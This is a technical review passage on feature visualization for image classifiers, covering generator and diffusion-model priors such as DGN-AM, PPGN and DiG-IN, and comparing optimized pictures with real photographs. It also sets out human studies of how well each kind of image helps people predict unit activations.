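The less the classifier resembled CaffeNet, the worse the pictures were. An AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of places still gave clear pictures, even though the generator had been trained on ImageNet images. GoogLeNet gave worse ones, and ResNet50, which differs more from CaffeNet, gave the worst. Yet ResNet50 was more accurate than GoogLeNet, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 93.3% of photographs, compared with 88.9% for GoogLeNet.

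Nguyen and colleagues were not sure whether the cause was the mismatch with the generator or the deterioration of gradients in deeper networks. In either case, differences between two classifiers' pictures may not reflect differences in what the classifiers learned. Training a new generator for each classifier would remove the mismatch but take much more computation.

For units inside CaffeNet, DGN-AM produced more realistic colors and textures than *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, but it rendered the faces of people and animals poorly. This is a serious weakness for studying classifiers with many face detectors. Its pictures of hidden units in the fully connected layers seemed to blend several objects.

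The method also tends to show only one facet of a unit. Starting from different random codes led to similar pictures, which resembled the nine photographs that activated the unit most. Maximizing two units at once can give more variety, but the unit that is easier to activate can dominate the result. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added the two activations and subtracted a penalty for the difference between them. With a penalty weight of 0.5, activations of 20 and 0 would score 20 − 10 = 10, while activations of 9 and 9 would score 18. Combining "candle" with "piano" produced a candle on a piano, and combining it with "prison" produced a prison at night. A successor called PPGN addressed the lack of variety more directly, by adding noise at each step and learning which codes are realistic.

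Nguyen and colleagues, like the developers of other methods, chose their settings by how the results looked. They tried random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and kept those that produced the best images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognizable it is.

A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, objected that this finding undermines the method's purpose. If recognizability is unrelated to activation, it is unclear why a more recognizable picture should reveal more about the unit. The unrecognizable pictures from less constrained methods might even activate it more. This is a good argument against ranking methods by the realism of their pictures. It is a weaker argument against using DGN-AM to study a unit, because the altered-class test shows that the method's pictures depend on what the unit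 has learned.

Another NIPS reviewer asked what the pictures add to the photographs that activate a unit most. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the grass probably matters to the unit. The generator weakens this argument because it learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it may add grass that the classifier never required. DeepDream used no generator, so similar reasoning about the arms in its dumbbell pictures avoids this problem.

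### Finding faults in other networks

The pictures sometimes led researchers to a fault they could then confirm with real data. Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM on a classifier that labels videos with one of 101 human activities. The classifier processes the frames in order, and its recurrent component can carry information from one frame to the next. For each activity they generated a 160-frame video, but the frames did not follow smoothly from one another.

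This alone was weak evidence, since the generator produces still images and does nothing to connect them. The researchers then shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the classifier's decisions barely changed, so it made little use of the order of events.

By 2019, Nguyen and colleagues had a similar example from a captioning network. They searched for images that would make it output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the caption still included a bird. They also proposed using the generated pictures to catch programming errors. If a bug swaps the color channels before images reach the classifier during training, the classifier's accuracy may look normal, but the pictures will have the wrong colors, as they did in the altered-class test.

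The 2016 generator is now mainly of historical interest because it depends on features from an old classifier, and later work has used better generators, including diffusion models. The search method is still in use. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) applied it to units in a face classifier, using StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces. The paper described generative models as an exception to the usual aim of choosing priors that add as little bias as possible.

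*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts from the code of a real photograph instead of a random code and follows the gradient through the generator until the classifier's output reaches a chosen value. Comparing the resulting image with the original shows a change that would alter the classifier's decision, although some differences may arise because the generator cannot reproduce the photograph exactly.

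## Sampling methods and diffusion models as priors

DGN-AM's pictures of a class look very similar. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, nearly all are close-ups of a single plant against a green background. Photographs picked at random from the class vary far more. Gradient ascent involves no randomness once the starting code is chosen, so two pictures can differ only if their starting codes lead to different peaks, and most starting codes lead to the same peak.

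In a search for the maximum score, even a tiny difference decides the outcome. Suppose three kinds of picture score 10, 9.9 and 9.8. The search should always return the first kind. A sampler that picks each kind with a probability proportional to e^score would return them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaced the search with a sampler, PPGN.

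### Three terms

PPGN aims to draw each image x as often as its probability given a class c. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to

p(x) × p(c | x).

The first factor is how likely x is among images in general, and the second is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. PPGN starts somewhere and repeats the step

new x = x + ε₁ × (gradient of log p(x)) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(c | x)) + noise,

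where the noise consists of random numbers with a standard deviation of ε₃. The first term moves x towards realistic images of any kind. The second raises the classifier's confidence in the class, and the third shakes the image so that it can leave a peak. To study a unit inside the network, one uses its activation in the second term.

PPGN's update rule comes from Langevin sampling, which ties the amount of noise to the step size. Nguyen and colleagues set the three weights separately because this worked better, and they left out the usual test that rejects some steps. PPGN therefore samples from the intended distribution only approximately.

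Earlier methods correspond to particular choices of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). Unconstrained ascent is (0, 1, 0). DGN-AM is (λ, 1, 0), applied to the code y instead of the pixels, with a bell curve centred on zero as its prior. The gradient of the logarithm of such a curve is proportional to −y, so the step becomes

new y = (1 − λ) × y + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(c | G(y))).

The first term only shrinks the code towards zero and contains no information about which codes real photographs produce. DGN-AM does not match this exactly, because it penalized the norm of the code instead of the squared norm and clipped each value.

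### A denoiser as a prior

Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the rule needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder can estimate this. It is a network that learns to restore images after researchers have added random noise to them. If R(x) is its output for x, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training, then

gradient of log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ².

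The difference between the restored image and the original points towards more likely images.

Suppose an image were a single number, and real images followed a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. At x = 10, the true gradient is −(10 − 5)/2² = −1.25. With σ = 1, the best possible denoiser turns 10 into 9, because numbers nearer 5 are more common, so the noise has probably pushed x upwards. The formula gives (9 − 10)/1 = −1. With σ = 0.1, the denoiser turns 10 into 9.98753, and the formula gives −1.247. The estimate becomes exact as σ approaches zero, provided the denoiser is good enough.

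### Where the variety came from

Nguyen and colleagues compared several versions by eye, using AlexNet as the classifier:

| Method | What it changes | Source of the first term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | pixels | a denoiser for images | blurry pictures that barely change over hundreds of steps |
| DGN-AM | code | no learned prior | better pictures, but still the same one after many steps |
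| PPGN-h | code | a denoiser for codes | about the same quality and variety as DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | code | the generator and AlexNet, with noise in training | better and more varied pictures |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | code | the generator and AlexNet, without noise in training | the best pictures, though they change slightly more slowly |

The last two versions use the generator and AlexNet in place of a separate denoiser. The generator turns the code into a picture, and AlexNet turns the picture into a new code. If the original code was unrealistic, the new one should be closer to a code that a real image would produce.

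The best version used weights of 10⁻⁵, 1 and 10⁻¹⁷. The third weight, which controls the noise, is so small that the variety must come mostly from the first term. A test on the class "planetarium" supports this. With the first term's weight, ε₁, at zero, the sampler stayed on one picture, as DGN-AM does. At small values of ε₁ it moved from one planetarium to another, and at the highest value it drifted through generic images because the prior overrode the class. Adding more noise often made the pictures worse without reliably making them change faster.

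PPGN works, but its derivation does not fully explain why. Its best prior never learned to remove noise from codes, so the gradient formula does not strictly apply, although the prior tolerated a fair amount of noise in practice.

The samples were also less varied than real photographs. On a measure of similarity between images of the same class, PPGN's samples scored 0.23 and ImageNet photographs 0.10. A separate classifier recognized 59.6% of PPGN's samples and 76.1% of the photographs.

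The most useful result for inspecting a classifier comes from a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. For this unit, PPGN produced human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. The houses were unexpected, and photographs of similar houses could confirm that the unit responds to them. PPGN does not reward pictures for differing from each other, as the diversity term in *Feature Visualization* does, so the differences are less likely to be artifacts of the method.

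However, the number of samples that show a facet does not indicate how strongly the unit responds to it. If the unit responds equally to two kinds of image, but the prior makes one kind nine times as likely, that kind will make up 90% of the samples.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that researchers have mixed into training images in varying amounts. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, does this on a small grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

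The mixture is

noisy value = √α × clean value + √(1 − α) × noise,

where a lower α means more noise. Suppose that α is 0.36, a noisy value is 1.6, and the network predicts that the noise in it is 0.5. The clean value would then be (1.6 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 2. This early guess may be poor, so the model does not jump to it. It moves to the next level, say α = 0.64, and mixes the guess with the same noise in the new proportions: 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. After 20 or more such steps, little noise remains.

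CLIP's text encoder turns the text prompt into a list of vectors, which the network uses at every step when it predicts the noise. In the version of the process described above, the same starting noise and vectors always produce the same picture. The process is therefore a generator whose inputs can be optimized, just as DGN-AM optimizes its code.

### Optimizing the inputs for one picture

An established technique called classifier guidance uses a classifier's gradient to correct the image at each denoising step. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, instead let the process finish and then go back to change its inputs:

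1. Choose random starting noise and an initial prompt, and give each denoising step its own copy of the prompt's vectors.
2. Run all the steps and decode the result into a picture.
3. Cut 16 random crops from the picture, add a little noise to each, and compute the unit's average activation.
4. Run the backward pass through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step.
5. Update the starting noise and all the copies of the vectors, then return to step 2.

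At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. DiG-IN adjusts the vectors for both prompts. Since the vectors no longer have to correspond to words, the search can reach pictures that would be hard to describe.

To find the initial prompt, a vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the unit most. Stable Diffusion draws eight pictures of each object, and the object whose pictures have the highest average activation becomes the prompt. The method therefore starts from dataset examples and can inherit their bias towards one facet. Augustin and colleagues say they aim to show one concept per neuron, not all of its concepts.

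They applied this to neurons in the last layer before the class scores of an SE-ResNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Four neurons responded to water, but each responded strongly to only one type and weakly to the pictures made for the other three neurons. Other neurons distinguished piles of reddish sand from larger chunks, or yellow leaves on the ground from green leaves in bushes.

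To study reliance on backgrounds, the researchers started from a real photograph and changed it to raise or lower a neuron's activation. They first found inputs that made Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph, then used a segmentation network to outline the object. The search maximized

activation − w × (squared change inside the outline),

where w is the weight of the penalty, so the background could change more freely than the object. To lower the activation, they minimized it under the same restriction.

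The classifier was a ResNet50 in which an earlier study had labelled certain neurons as spurious, meaning that they respond to something other than the class object. Raising the activation of one of these neurons added sand to a photograph of a fiddler crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The same happened with dry grass for "prairie chicken". The classifier's confidence in the class changed dramatically even though the animals hardly changed.

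In another test, the researchers maximized a combination of neurons associated with "great white shark", starting from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark". The boat and the alligator were still visible, and no part of a shark had appeared.

### Optimizing one prompt for many pictures

DiG-IN can fit its inputs so closely to one picture that they say little about any other. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, look for a single prompt that works with any starting noise:

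t* = arg max [average of f(G(z, t)) over random starting noise z],

where t is the prompt and G(z, t) is the picture that the diffusion model makes from it. In practice, each step of the search draws new noise, makes a picture, and follows the gradient back to the prompt. When Pennisi and colleagues used the same noise throughout, the prompt lost its ability to produce varied pictures. To keep the computation manageable, they use a faster diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

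The prompt can combine ordinary text with vectors that the search may change. For example, the text "the shape of" followed by one free vector would steer the search towards shapes that activate the unit. The optimized vector usually does not correspond to any word, though one variant of the method allows only real words so that people can read the result.

Pennisi and colleagues also use the pictures to look for spurious features automatically. For each class, they take the five most important features in the layer before the class scores and then:

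1. optimize a prompt to raise both the feature and the class score;
2. generate ten pictures from it;
3. have a detection network look for the class object by name, and a segmentation network outline it;
4. label the feature spurious if the object's average share of the pixels is below a threshold.

They tested this on a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. The test covered 90 ImageNet classes whose top five features people had already labelled, with 15 classes for each number of spurious features from zero to five. They also ran a user study. In one example, the pictures that maximized "padlock" showed a wood pattern but no padlock.

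The missing padlock is better evidence about the classifier than a visible one would be. A diffusion model may generate a padlock on a wooden door because the two often occur together. If it generates only wood and the classifier still outputs "padlock", the padlock was not necessary for that label.

Step 4 is less reliable because it depends on two more networks and a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 5% and a feature's pictures always showed a bee that filled 3% of the image. The method would classify it as spurious even if the feature responded only to the bee. The detector could also miss an object that the diffusion model drew badly.

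According to Pennisi and colleagues, DGN-AM can find only biases that its generator's training data allow, while a text-based search can explore new patterns. This seems to be a difference of degree, since a text-to-image model is also limited by its training data.

Later work relies more on words to explain classifiers. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) has a vision-language model compile a hierarchy of attributes, then uses text-to-image diffusion to explain classifiers for faces, architecture and retinal images. The attributes are easier to read than an optimized vector, but the hierarchy may omit one that the classifier relies on. *DEXTER* (2025) combines diffusion-guided explanations of vision models with reasoning in text.

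### When the diffusion model is the network under study

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, May 2026) introduced latent visualization by optimization, which sounds similar but is used to show what features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 respond to. The work involves no classifier, so its results do not show how well diffusion models serve as priors for inspecting one.

The method picks a denoising step at which a feature is often active, then uses gradient ascent to change the small grid that the decoder turns into pixels. To get a starting image, it generates a picture while amplifying the same feature. When the researchers started from random noise instead, every result they tested was noise.

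They compared the layer's channels with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. One autoencoder feature produced diagonal strokes from the top left to the bottom right, at all the denoising steps they examined and with different random seeds. The dataset examples for this feature had no object in common, only a similar diagonal arrangement that would be easy to overlook.

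The starting images for this feature showed no consistent diagonal, so the optimization must have added it. In another case, a house-like pattern that seemed to belong to one channel also appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, so it came from the seed. The same check would be useful for classifiers, where a detail that appears for many unrelated units probably comes from the generator or the starting noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all their results by eye.

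### What the prior can hide

A strong prior makes pictures easier to recognize but harder to interpret, because it determines every detail that the activation does not. For example, DGN-AM may add grass under a lawn mower. A diffusion model can fill in such details so convincingly that viewers can't tell from the picture that they came from the prior.

One way to test for this is to keep the generator and change the classifier, as the altered-class test did for DGN-AM. Augustin and colleagues changed the same photographs into the same target classes with each of four classifiers. The results sometimes differed strongly, and since everything else was the same, the differences came from the classifiers. But this comparison can't identify the source of details that all four pictures share, which may come from the generator or from something the classifiers have in common.

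The generator can also be tested without the classifier's gradient. Ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures of "water" activated two of the SE-ResNet's water neurons much less than the top training photographs did, while DiG-IN's pictures activated them more than those photographs. The optimization therefore added something that raised the neurons' activation and that the word "water" did not supply. The comparison does not identify which visible detail was responsible.

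Editing a photograph both to raise and to lower a neuron's activation helps identify which details affect it. If sand appears when the activation rises and disappears when it falls, the sand is unlikely to be unrelated to the neuron. Still, the diffusion model may change the color and texture of the ground together, so the neuron might respond to only one of them.

For eight neurons, Augustin and colleagues also used an attribution method to measure what share of the activation came from outside the object. The share was 0.77 to 0.86 for the four neurons labelled spurious and 0.31 to 0.50 for the four labelled as responding to the object. These results agree with the labels, but the researchers point out that their penalty on changing the object raises the share for every neuron.

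The best check is to test real photographs instead of generated pictures. Augustin and colleagues did this for a version of CLIP that classifies images by comparing them with class names. They first generated pictures that CLIP assigned to a class with high confidence and a convolutional classifier did not. CLIP labelled pictures of stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and a picture of an ordinary spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". They then found many real examples of both errors in a large collection of web images. CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge", so the generated picture had revealed a common error.

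Some leads were weaker than others. CLIP also gave the label "space bar" to a picture of those words against a background of stars, but the researchers found only a few real images like it. The convolutional classifier also mislabelled some photographs of waffles as "waffle iron", so that error was not unique to CLIP.

None of these checks can reveal a pattern that the generator cannot draw. Stable Diffusion has trouble with hands and feet, and in one test it drew a person because it did not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of dog. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a classifier's weakness if Stable Diffusion cannot produce the images that expose it.

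DiG-IN's prior excludes some patterns that strongly activate neurons. For the spurious neurons in the ResNet50, an older method that changes the pixels directly reached higher activations than DiG-IN, but with mostly artificial patterns that usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the associated class. DiG-IN's pictures are the better guide to how these neurons affect the classification of photographs, but they don't show that the neurons also respond to the artificial patterns.

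## How the images of the same unit differ between methods

Two methods can produce different pictures of the same unit, and the differences help show what each method adds or leaves out. Published comparisons mostly place the photographs that most strongly activate a unit beside pictures from single-channel optimization or DGN-AM. They don't include DeepDream, because its objective covers a whole layer.

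### Baseballs or stripes

*Feature Visualization* makes its case for optimization with four channels from mixed4a, a block in the middle of GoogLeNet. Koop (2021), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the captions, which contrast a first guess with what the channel may really detect:

| Channel | Guess from the photographs | Guess from the optimized picture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | baseballs | stripes |
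| 240 | animal faces | snouts |
| 453 | clouds | fluffiness |
| 492 | buildings | sky |

A reader can't tell from the photographs alone which part of the scene matters. Every animal face in them has a snout, so more faces like these would not reveal whether the rest of the face contributes. The optimized pictures don't show where the pattern occurs in practice, so someone who saw only the stripes would not know that baseballs are among the striped things that activate channel 6 most.

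These are four of the layer's 508 channels, presumably chosen because the contrast is clear. The article does not report how channel 6 responds to a striped shirt, or channel 492 to an empty sky, so the second guesses are plausible but untested.

### When the optimized picture misleads

The single optimized picture for channel 143 of the same layer looks like the top of a dog's head, although the channel responds mostly to fur. The channel's top photographs, unlike the optimized picture, show that it does not need eyes, because one of them is of a spoon.

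The eyes in the single picture may still raise the activation. Suppose fur adds 5 to the activation and eyes add 1. Gradient ascent draws both because both help, and the picture doesn't show that the eyes contribute only a sixth of the total. It shows that fur and eyes together are enough to activate the channel, but only the spoon shows that the eyes are unnecessary.

For channel 55 of mixed4e, a later block, the varied pictures show cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same channel as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimized pictures show eyes with whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. This is evidence against a common element that photographs of cats and cars could suggest, such as a pair of bright round shapes that might be eyes or headlights. But both descriptions depend on people interpreting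 the pictures, and they differ in that *Zoom In* lists legs where the 2017 article lists foxes.

The methods sometimes give consistent results. *Zoom In* describes channels in an earlier layer that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Optimization reliably produces curves for these channels, and the photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Photographs that activate them moderately show that they also respond, less strongly, to imperfect or tilted curves, which the optimized pictures cannot show. For a channel that detects dog heads, the optimized picture has an impossible geometry, but the photographs confirm that the channel responds to real dogs' heads.

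### Photographs beside a generator's pictures

A photograph of a lawn mower on grass cannot show whether the grass affects the unit's output. DGN-AM's picture cannot show this either, because the grass may come from the generator.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the two methods on unit 106 in the fifth layer of a scene classifier. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people had labelled this unit's cutouts from real photographs as television screens. DGN-AM generated images of screens too, but also of people on television. Nguyen and colleagues present the people as information that the photographs had not supplied.

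Real screens often show people, so the generator may instead have drawn a typical screen for a unit that responds to screens regardless of what they show. The comparison also displays only five photographs, while Zhou and colleagues showed their workers 60 cutouts per unit, and some of the others may have contained people. For the remaining units in the comparison, the generated pictures led to the same conclusions as the photographs.

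Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that DGN-AM's pictures for similar classes were sometimes impossible to tell apart. To find out whether the method caused this, they compared the generated pictures for four pairs of such classes with the four training photographs that had the highest activations. In both the photographs and the generated pictures, bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs, impalas had longer horns and a yellower coat than hartebeests, and Indian and African elephants looked almost the same.

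This comparison makes it unlikely that the generator erased an obvious difference between the elephants. But neither kind of picture shows what the classifier uses to separate the two species, because neither method takes the other class's logit into account. In a preliminary test, the researchers maximized the class probabilities instead and got distinct patterns for the two elephants. They did not publish those pictures and said the patterns still needed interpretation.

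The generator can also hide a feature that simpler priors reveal. For several units in CaffeNet, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* showed animal faces that DGN-AM drew badly. Someone who saw only DGN-AM's pictures might not have recognized these units as face detectors.

### Causes and correlates

According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the advantage of optimization is that it "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) lists this among researchers' expectations of the technique, and Zhu and Cangelosi repeat the idea in 2025. The reasoning, given in *Zoom In*, is that gradient ascent adds things to the picture only to raise the activation, so whatever appears there must be a cause.

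A simple channel shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that

activation = 2 × stripes + 0 × ball + 3 × p,

where p is the strength of a fine pixel pattern that no photograph contains. In the photographs, the strongest stripes are on baseballs. A dataset search therefore returns baseballs, and a viewer may wrongly conclude that the ball matters. Gradient ascent leaves out the ball, because adding one would not change the activation. It also adds p, and it adds more of p than of the stripes.

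Optimization has removed an accident of the dataset and added the pattern p. Adding p to any image would raise the channel's activation, so in one sense p is a cause. But p is zero in every photograph, so all of the channel's activation on real images comes from the stripes. To learn how the classifier handles photographs, we need the causes that occur in them.

A prior can often suppress p. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimized images to match mixtures of activations that stand for concepts such as "cat" and "pool table". Without a prior, the images often contained high-frequency artifacts. With random transformations at each step, the images showed exaggerated features of the concept but could still be hard to interpret.

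But stronger priors bring correlations back. In its ranking of methods, *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but have less connection to real use, while strong constraints give realistic images that may mislead. The lawn mower on grass is an example of a realistic image that may mislead.

Even a weak prior can add features to an image that do not contribute to the unit's activation. Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit responds only to the first. The 2017 recipe stores the image as waves, here a broad wave that brightens both pixels and a fine one that brightens the first and darkens the second. If the broad wave has a scale of 10 and the fine wave a scale of 1, the gradients for their coefficients are 10 and 1. A gradient step then changes the first pixel in proportion to 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 and the second in proportion to 10 ×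 10 − 1 × 1 = 99. The second pixel brightens almost as much as the first, although it has no effect on the unit. Adam makes the steps for the two coefficients more equal, but even with equal steps the changes would be in proportion to 11 and 9. The argument in *Zoom In* is therefore strictly true only of plain gradient ascent on pixels, which produces noise.

An irrelevant feature that correlates with a class in the training data can also determine the classifier's output. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier whose creators deliberately trained it on images where wolves were always in snow and huskies never were. It labelled huskies in snow as wolves and wolves without snow as huskies. Because snow determined the label, a picture of snow would be a correct visualization of the "wolf" output.

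The training photographs could not have shown that the classifier relied on snow to recognize wolves, since all the wolves in them were in snow. A photograph of a husky in snow was enough to reveal this, without any optimization. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues also mention an unplanned bias. ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce often contain spoons, and another study found that spoons mattered to the classification of "chocolate sauce".

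Optimization has a clearer advantage for studying combinations of features that photographs rarely contain. If two channels are always active together in photographs of dogs, a dataset search cannot show whether one could be active without the other. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, used optimization to explore which combinations of two features are possible in GoogLeNet. They report that this can reveal dependencies that are hard to infer from responses to natural images alone.

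In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) propose a practical test of the causal claim. Someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes the activation. For example, if a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than its whole face, covering the snout should make little difference. They point out that knowing where a function has its maximum is generally not enough to describe it. In their experiment, optimized pictures gave people no significant advantage over photographs.

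The causal claim is therefore too strong. If an optimized picture activates the unit strongly without a particular detail, the unit does not need that detail. A detail that keeps appearing in optimized pictures probably raises the activation, but only photographs can show whether it does so in practice. Photographs can also reveal a second kind of image that activates the unit and that the optimization missed, so *Zoom In* recommends using both photographs and optimized pictures.

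### The methods side by side

Realism varies within each family of methods. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction, on the grounds that fixing the strength of each wave keeps the image within the natural image distribution. That claim is too strong, because CLIP recognized far fewer MACO pictures than real photographs in tests by Görgün and colleagues.

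Synthetic methods usually need gradients, but the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) changes images without them. In one experiment, the researchers took 12 class outputs of a ResNet50 and, for each, 10 photographs that strongly activated it. They changed every photograph in two ways, once to alter it substantially while keeping the activation the same, and once to suppress the unit's activation with as little change as possible. Both worked, and the first set of changed photographs shows how much of an image can vary without affecting the unit's activation, which a single image that maximizes the activation cannot show.

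In the table, "single-channel optimization" means the 2017 recipe unless another method is named.

| | Dataset search | DeepDream | Single-channel optimization | Generative priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | real photographs | a photograph with unreal patterns growing over it | low, with exaggerated and repeated patterns | high, though it depends on the generator |
| Context shown | everything in the photograph, relevant or not | the scene in the starting picture | little, mostly patterns that raise the activation | often a full scene, parts of which may come from the generator |
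| Variety | wide across the whole range of activations, but the top few may show one facet | depends on the starting picture, though a few patterns dominate | usually one facet, more with a diversity term | usually one facet with DGN-AM, several with PPGN |
| Typical artifacts | none in the image, but misleading correlations | eyes and animal parts in unlikely places | high-frequency noise, impossible geometry, unrelated details from the diversity term | added context, badly drawn faces, no patterns that the generator cannot draw |
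| Data needed | a large collection of suitable images | one picture, or only noise | color statistics from photographs; VITAL also needs reference images | a trained generator, which itself needed many images |
| Gradients needed | no | yes | yes, though gradient-free alternatives exist | yes, through both the classifier and the generator |
| Question it answers best | Which real images activate this unit, and how strongly? | What does this layer detect in this picture? | Which patterns are enough to activate this channel? | What could a realistic image that activates this unit look like? |

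## How well people predict activations from the images

If a picture shows what a channel detects, it should help people predict how the channel will respond to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using pictures made by the 2017 recipe for single-channel optimization. As a simple baseline, they also tested the real photographs that activate each channel most, and were surprised to find that these helped people more than the optimized pictures.

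### One trial

Each trial uses one channel of GoogLeNet. The right side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, and the left side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Two other photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, appear in the middle. To choose the one that activates the channel strongly, the participant clicks a number from 1 to 3, which also records how confident they are. The screen then shows the correct answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

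The reference images are either all real or all optimized. To make optimized images for the left side, the researchers minimized the channel's activation instead of maximizing it. They measured the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, so these images can show patterns that make the activation negative.

The two test images in the middle are always real photographs, because people mostly want to know how a classifier handles real images. To choose them, the researchers ranked the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by the channel's mean activation. In trials with nine reference images per side, the strongly activating test photograph ranked between 91st and 110th, and the other was among the 20 lowest. Participants saw different photographs for the same channel, so the results would depend less on any single image.

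### Photographs did better

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The researchers picked 36 at random and 9 because they seemed easy to interpret. Participants were right 82% of the time (±4 percentage points) with optimized reference images and 92% of the time (±2) with real ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with real images.

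The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and used 80 channels from five layers. With nine reference images on each side, participants scored 91% with real images, about the same as in the first experiment, and 72% with optimized ones, down from 82%. Both the channels and the participants were different, so we can't tell why the score fell, but the 82% is clearly not a stable estimate.

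Some trials in the second experiment showed only one reference image, a strongly activating one. Participants still predicted better with real images, at 73% accuracy against 64% with optimized ones (65% in the paper's abstract). Going from that single image to nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones added 18 points for real images but only 8 for optimized ones. Experts did not do significantly better than other participants.

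The weakly activating images, shown on the left, also helped. Some participants said that if one test photograph clearly resembled them, they chose the other. Part of the score therefore comes from seeing what lowers a channel's activation, which strongly activating images alone cannot show.

Results also varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel in block 4d, four of the ten participants in the first experiment were right with optimized images and nine with real ones. For a channel in the last block, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to rule out chance, especially since these two are extreme cases picked from 45 channels. Still, the differences are a reason not to assume that photographs are the better guide to every channel.

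Borowski and colleagues also checked whether examples hand-picked by researchers make the method look better than it is. Participants did slightly better on the nine hand-picked channels than on the random ones, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for both kinds of reference image. Any effect of selection is probably small.

### What extreme test photographs do to the scores

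Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by taking the test photographs from the two ends of the ranking, because they wanted to estimate the most that people could learn from the images. As a result, a rough idea of what the channel detects is often enough to choose correctly. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a channel has an activation of about 10 for dachshunds and 5 for other dogs. Someone who thinks it detects dogs in general will still correctly choose a dachshund over a truck, and the test never includes a choice between a dachshund and a poodle.

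Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much the scores depend on this choice. They repeated the task for two versions of ResNet50, keeping the reference images as extreme as before but using less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. A photograph at that percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, and ranks around 10,000th in a collection of a million.

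Scores fell sharply with real reference images and came close to chance with optimized ones. The researchers then tried the 95th and 85th percentiles with real reference images only, and scores fell further. So the images help people recognize a unit's strongest responses but help much less with the rest of its range, where most photographs fall.

The harder test would be unfair if the test photographs were a different kind of image from the references. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that they are not, because the activations form a single, smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. This is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive. The dachshund channel could have a smooth distribution even if its highest activations came mostly from dachshunds and its lower ones from other dogs.

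Extreme test photographs may also favour real reference images. Suppose a channel detects stripes, but the real reference images and the strongly activating test photograph all show baseballs. Someone who wrongly concludes that the channel detects baseballs will still choose correctly. Someone who sees optimized stripes has a better idea of what the channel detects, but is more likely to choose wrongly because they have to notice the stitching on the ball. If the test photograph showed a striped shirt instead, the person who saw the optimized stripes would be more likely to choose correctly than the person who saw baseballs.

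Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain what units do with natural images. They add that supporters of optimized images often say it is an advantage that the images aren't limited to natural ones, because they should then show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. This is a good reply if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't settle whether people who saw the photographs knew which part of them mattered.

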